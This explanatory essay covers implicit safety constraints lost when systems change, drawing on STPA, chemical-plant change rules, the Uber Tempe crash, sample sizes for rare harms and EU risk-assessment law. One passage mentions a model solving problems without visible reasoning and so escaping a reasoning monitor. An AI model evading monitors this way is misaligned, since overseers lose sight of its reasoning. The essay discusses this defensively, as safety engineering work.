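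Statistics can shorten the list but can't rank it by importance. The properties about strangers and photographs may have held equally reliably in the old system, and the new system may break both by a wide margin. To pick the first, a reviewer has to imagine a harm it could have limited, such as an adult contacting a child or a crowd mocking someone they will never meet. A reviewer worried about phone bills would pick the limit on video length instead.

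The tool also can't report properties that depend on data nobody recorded. If the logs don't record whether the viewer follows the author, the tool will miss the first two properties. If they omit users' ages, it will miss the fact that adults rarely saw posts by children they didn't know. So it helps if engineers already have some idea of the harm when they decide what to log.

### Constraint, preference or lack of opportunity

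The old feed's software was built to increase engagement, yet it left out many engaging posts by strangers. Under Scobee and Sastry's procedure, this looks like a constraint. But the logs could look the same whether the company prohibited such posts, users preferred their friends' posts, or the software couldn't search through everyone else's. The evidence for the third explanation comes from the 2022 memo about the "discovery engine", not from the feed's behavior.

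In the three-by-three grid, behavior may reveal little about whether the center is banned or merely disliked. Suppose nothing is banned, but walkers count crossing the center as a loss of 5 points. They would avoid it over 99% of the time, and the ten demonstrations would be 93% as probable as under a complete ban. Ten more walks would hardly help. A 10-point bonus for crossing the center would distinguish the two explanations at once, because 99% of the walkers who merely dislike it would then cross, while none of those who obey a ban would.

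*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that methods in this field usually get around the problem by assuming the reward is known and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. With real people, the reward is seldom known. An alternative is to treat every constraint as a strong dislike and add it to the reward, but *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that such a reward may not carry over when the environment or the constraints change. For example, a 5-point dislike of the center no longer keeps walkers out if someone offers them a large enough bonus.

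A reviewer looking for implicit safeguards mainly needs to know what the old system never did, because a lack of opportunity can protect people as well as a prohibition can. Telling the two apart matters more in training robots, where the goal is to learn what the owner prohibits. The distinction still helps a reviewer choose a replacement, since a company can keep enforcing a rule but can't easily make its search worse again.

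When nobody can identify the constraint, a designer can still limit how far the new system departs from the old one, as a quantilizer does. Similarly, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) restricts a new policy to mixtures of behavior that safe demonstrators have already shown. It proves that this guarantees safety even when the rewards are unknown, which inferring a reward alone cannot do. But the restriction rules out everything outside those mixtures, so a feed built this way could never show a larger share of strangers' posts than the most open feed it learned from, even if the extra posts were harmless.

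## Reviewing and testing a change for what it removes

A list of everything an old system never did can run to hundreds of entries, so a team needs a way to tell which ones matter before it changes anything. The best-known advice comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In a passage from *The Thing* (1929), reproduced in The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*, a reformer comes across a fence on a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses and tells the first to go away and think. If the first can come back and explain the fence's use, the wiser reformer may allow its destruction.

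### Why the builder's reason is not enough

Chesterton goes on to defend the advice by pointing out that fences do not grow by themselves, so "some person had some reason" for building this one (quoted in Muehlenberg, 2022, *On Chesterton's Fence*). That is a good argument against assuming that a fence is useless. But it leads a reformer to look for the builder's purpose, and an implicit safety constraint protects people from something its builder may never have considered.

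Suppose an engineer had asked in 2022 why Facebook limited its feed to a user's connections. The engineer could have learned the original reasons, seen that better prediction software had made them obsolete, and removed the limit without finding out whether it kept strangers away from children.

It is more useful to ask what the structure prevents now than what it was for. Suppose a farmer built a fence to mark the edge of a field, and a playground later opened next door. A land registry now records the boundary, so the fence has lost its original purpose, but it keeps the farmer's bull away from the children. A reviewer would probably notice this by imagining the field without the fence, but not by reading the farmer's papers.

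Programmers sometimes delete a file that looks unused without checking its history, then see whether the program still passes its tests. This works for anything the tests cover, but by definition they don't cover implicit constraints.

### Working backward from a loss

Safety engineers use a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from harms instead of from the purposes of parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. The four steps below follow the description in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025). The example, a spacecraft coming in to land, is from *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024).

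1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to them. The loss is a crash, and the hazard is a lander with its thrusters off while still in the air. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: the thrusters must stay available until touchdown.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. Here a computer controls the thrusters and receives a touchdown signal.
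3. Look for unsafe control actions. For each action, consider what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short. Disabling the thrusters in the air is unsafe.
4. Find out what could cause each unsafe action. The legs vibrate as they unfold, the vibration triggers the touchdown signal, and the computer wrongly concludes that the lander is on the ground.

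*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies the method to AI systems, points out that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop is operating properly. This applies to implicit constraints, which usually disappear without anything breaking.

STPA can reveal an implicit constraint if the analysts ask what stops each hazard. If the delivery firm had asked what stopped its vans from crashing at motorway speed, the answer would have been that they couldn't go that fast. But people tend to diagram the things they already think of as controls, so they may leave out a weak engine.

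*Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's book on system safety, warns that changes to a system or its surroundings can violate the assumptions behind the original hazard analysis. Engineers therefore need to record those assumptions where others can find them when something changes. In *A systems approach*, Leveson also uses such assumptions as the basis for leading indicators, early signs that risk is rising.

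### STPA on machine learning

Hong and colleagues tried the method on an ordinary product, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. They said they would not otherwise have anticipated the hazard that the app might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions.

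They also treated replacing the language model as a control action that can go wrong in its own ways. For instance, data scientists might upgrade too early because they trusted the new version's improvements and didn't check how it worked with the rest of the system. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o failed in roughly this way.

STPA normally takes experts a long time, but Hong and colleagues argue that language models could make it practical for everyday software. Generating hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The team designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards, and it didn't test whether the list was complete or which hazards were likely. People still have to judge the hazards, which takes more work than generating them.

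When a system learns its own behavior, analysts can't find the causes in a diagram. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore combined STPA with experiments on a simulated delivery drone trained by reinforcement learning in *RL-STPA*. They divided its flight into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, then varied the conditions during obstacle avoidance.

| Wind speed, meters per second | Drone got past the tree |
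|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Calm air had been keeping the drone out of the trees. The team could then record an operating limit on wind speed of 4.5 meters per second, or train the drone in stronger wind. In still air the drone always reached the other side, but it sometimes came closer to the tree than the required minimum of 0.25 meters, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

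Varying something the old system held constant is a good way to look for implicit constraints, but the sample here was small. The team reports 20 flights for the calm and medium-wind tests, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Senczyszyn and colleagues say their method isn't guaranteed to find every way to fail.

An AI model's capability is another condition that can change. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities. If they fall short, the developer must either strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can handle. Under such a rule, a model that learns to solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning would trigger a review, even if nobody had changed the monitor that reads the reasoning.

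Feeds are harder to analyze than drones. In *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, Liu and Dean (2022) argue that engineers can define a drone collision and measure a distance, but have no agreed definition of an accident for a recommender and can't directly observe whether it is making someone depressed. One of their examples is Facebook's 2018 decision to prioritize posts with long comments, which internal reports later linked to more toxicity. They suggest that long comments may not have been strongly associated with toxic posts until people adapted to the new ranking. If so, reviewers using data from before the change would have found little to worry about.

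The failure in another of their examples is easier to anticipate. YouTube Kids relied on viewers to flag disturbing videos, but young children may not recognize one or know how to report it. Flagging was an explicit safeguard that depended on an unstated assumption about who was watching. An analyst who drew the feedback loop would have had to identify children as the ones reporting videos.

### Management of change in chemical plants

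STPA tells people how to analyze a system but not when they have to do it. The US chemical industry has a rule for that. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) introduced it to prevent chemical accidents or limit their consequences. (OSHA is the federal regulator for workplace safety.)

The current eCFR version of *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before a change, employers must address its technical basis, its impact on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who has to authorize it. They must also inform and train the affected workers before startup, and update their safety records, which include safe upper and lower limits for quantities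 such as temperature and pressure, and the consequences of going outside them.

This review catches changes that people make for reasons unrelated to safety, because a team can't skip the review by saying it only wanted to save money. A company could adopt the same practice for feeds or training recipes without a law requiring it.

The rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A plant can therefore swap one valve for another of the same specification without a review. But the specification doesn't include implicit constraints. If the old valve prevented a dangerous pressure surge because it happened to open slowly, a faster valve could meet every written requirement and still cause an accident. SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind… is it really?* challenges the industry's habit of accepting a valve as equivalent because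 its materials, pressure rating and temperature rating match. A sensible extra check is to compare how the old and new parts behave in use, including in ways the specification doesn't cover.

A staffing cut can count as a change too. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memo to OSHA's regional offices, explains that if a plant reduces the number of people running a covered process, those who remain may no longer be able to follow the existing procedures. The employer then has to manage the reduction as a change and ensure that operations remain safe in emergencies as well as on normal days.

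### The second person in Uber's test cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in detail a safeguard that the company had removed about five months earlier.

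Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told investigators that this was an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road.

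On the night of the crash, the operator was alone and was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward it, once for 26.5 seconds. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her correctly or predicted her path. The Board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

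The Board concluded that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safety redundancy. A second person could have spotted danger, and would also have reminded the driver of the job. Details in the Board's report suggest that the change also removed the person most likely to report a driver for breaking the rules, the colleague in the passenger seat. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and managers usually checked the in-car video only after someone had reported a possible violation.

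This fits the definition of an implicit constraint fairly well. Uber put the tagger there to collect data. The company banned phone use in writing, but the Board describes no earlier requirement for the tagger to help enforce the ban. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber brought back the second person and explicitly assigned them to act as a redundant monitor.

The causal evidence is weaker because nobody compared how often drivers looked away with and without a colleague beside them. Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but the report doesn't separate those who were alone from those who weren't. A tagger absorbed in a laptop might also have missed the pedestrian. Still, an operator seems unlikely to watch television for most of a trip next to a colleague who was expected to report it. In its statement of probable cause, the Board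 named the operator's distraction and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

Uber had also switched off explicit safeguards in the same car, which is a different kind of loss because everyone involved knew what emergency brakes were for. Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking both shut down whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritize between two sets of commands. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's own software delayed hard braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and didn't brake in an emergency if that would only make the impact less severe. Each of these choices made the car more dependent on the person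 watching the road.

The chemical rule didn't apply to cars, but a similar review would probably have caught the problem. Cutting a crew from two to one is the kind of change Fairfax's memo describes. In an STPA diagram, the driver is the last controller able to brake. "Driver does not brake" is an obvious unsafe action, and inattention is an obvious cause of it, since people are known to be bad at watching automation that rarely fails. The reviewers would then have had to list what kept drivers attentive.

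They could have missed it if they had worked from job descriptions. The tagger's job was to take notes, and the tablet made that easy, so the descriptions would have shown no loss. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, a paper on keeping written safety arguments up to date, warns that a minor change to an operator's role can look harmless and still matter a great deal. The chemical rule offers some protection by requiring every hazard-analysis team to include someone with experience of the particular process. Someone who had sat in both seats would have known that the tagger also provided company.

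Uber had nobody to run such a review, because it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The change could still have gone ahead after a review. The cars already had cameras pointed at the driver, and after the crash Uber installed a system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. One operator might have been enough if that system had been in place from the start.

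### How many users it takes to see a rare harm

Reviewers can only catch problems they think of, so companies should also measure what happens. Many already use holdouts, which withhold a change from some users for comparison, but the outcomes a court reported from Meta's test of Reels all concerned use of the app. A company could measure harms in the same experiment, for example by counting hostile comments and reports of unwanted contact, or by asking users about their sleep. Serious harms are often rare, which makes them hard to detect this way.

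Suppose a harm affects a proportion p₁ of users without the change and p₂ with it. When both are small, the number of users needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the change has no effect. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If the change doubles the harm from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, n is about 2.4 million. The company would expect about 24 cases in the group without the change and 47 in the group with it.

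The table gives the number of users needed in each group for other rates and smaller increases.

| Usual rate of harm | To detect a doubling | To detect a 50% rise | To detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24,000 | 78,000 | 1.65 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 7.8 million | 165 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 24 million | 78 million | 1.65 billion |

Meta can run a test on 2.4 million people, but most companies can't, and a smaller test can make a harmful change look safe. With 100,000 users in each group, the company would expect one case without the change and two with it, and about 39% of the time the group with the change would have no more cases than the other. Finding "no significant increase" would therefore be almost no evidence that the harm hadn't doubled.

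Testing for many harms at once also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent measures and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by 20, which raises the required size of each group from 2.4 million to about 4.5 million.

There are two good ways to reduce the number of users the test needs. The company can measure a more common event that tends to come before the harm, such as messages from unknown adults to children, instead of waiting for confirmed cases of exploitation. This works only if the change affects the early event and the harm together. Or it can measure the harm only among the people most at risk. If all the cases fall among an identifiable 1% of users, the rate among those users is 1 in 1,000, and 24,000 of them in each arm of the test are enough to detect a doubling. The company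 has to guess who is at risk before the test begins, and a good hazard analysis helps it do that.

### Harms that the comparison misses

A four-week experiment can't detect harms that take longer to appear, such as a depression that develops over two years. Keeping a small holdout group on the old feed for years would help, but the change still affects the people in it. If their friends stop posting because everyone else has moved on to strangers' videos, their follow-based feed becomes emptier, and the company ends up comparing the new feed with a worse version of the old one.

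A comparison between users can also fail when the harm falls on someone other than the users who get the change. Suppose a company shows strangers' videos to 10% of viewers, and some of those viewers leave cruel comments. They can mock any author, whether or not that author has the new feed, so authors in both groups receive the same extra abuse and the experiment shows no difference between them. If the extra abuse grows in proportion to the number of viewers with the new feed, it will be ten times as great after a full launch.

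To detect this, the company could change the feed in some regions and compare them with the others, as long as most viewers are in the same region as the authors they see. But 40 regions provide far fewer independent comparisons than millions of users, and regions differ in many other ways. People with no account, such as someone filmed on a bus, don't appear in the data unless the company sets up a way to hear from them. The woman who died in Tempe was not an Uber passenger or employee, so a survey of either group would not have included her.

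### The European duty to assess risk first

The European Union requires a form of advance review from the largest platforms. Under Article 34 of its Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to children, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. They must also assess these risks before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact" on them. The assessments must cover the design of their recommender systems.

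The European Commission enforced the duty against TikTok in 2024. That April, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app with a rewards program, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission asked for the risk assessment and, when TikTok missed the deadline, opened formal proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the program. It was concerned that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. It then promised to withdraw the program from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August.

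The program may have weakened an ordinary limit on viewing, which is that people usually stop watching when the videos bore them. Nobody designed boredom as a safeguard, and paying people to continue gives them a reason to ignore it. The Commission settled the case without finding that TikTok had broken the law and without measuring any harm, so the case doesn't show whether the program had this effect. It does show that a regulator can act within days over a missing assessment, whereas proving addiction would have taken years.

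Article 34 has a weakness similar to the exemption for replacements in kind. A company must assess a new function in advance only if the function is likely to have a critical impact on the risks, and the company itself makes the first judgment about that. Paying users to watch is conspicuous, but a faster candidate-generation system that opens a feed to a thousand times as many posts could look like routine engineering. The annual assessment might identify the problem later, but only after the change had reached everyone.

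### Whether such reviews protect every status quo

Rory Sutherland (2016), an advertising executive writing in *The Spectator*, called Chesterton's fence "in some ways a very simple defence of conservatism". A critic can turn this into a serious objection. Every existing structure prevents something, so an opponent of any change can always name a danger, and testing can't prove that a rare harm won't increase. Nobody has to file a review to leave things as they are. If self-driving cars eventually save lives, each year of delay also has victims, though no investigator will report on them.

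The objection is right about unlimited review. It also identifies a bias that reviewers should correct by assessing the old system the same way as the new one. For example, the follow graph may have made bullying among classmates worse, and a review that listed only the harms it prevented would have been biased against the change. Reviewers can also require an objector to name a specific harm, explain how the old structure limited it and say what measurement would settle the matter.

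The effort spent on review can depend on how many people a change reaches and how easily the company can undo it. A change to a button's color that takes a minute to reverse needs almost no review. For larger changes, a gradual release can replace much of the review. Suppose a change doubles a harm from 1 to 2 cases per 100,000 users a month. Releasing it to 500 million people at once causes 5,000 extra cases in the first month. Releasing it to one million causes ten, and the company has close to an 80% chance of detecting the increase by comparing that million with everyone else, whose rate it knows almost exactly.

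Reviewers should also check whether a change can be reversed, since people tend to assume it can. OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o in about a day. Meta could restore the old ranking code nearly as fast, but it couldn't restore the old follow graph or the friends' posts that used to fill the feed.
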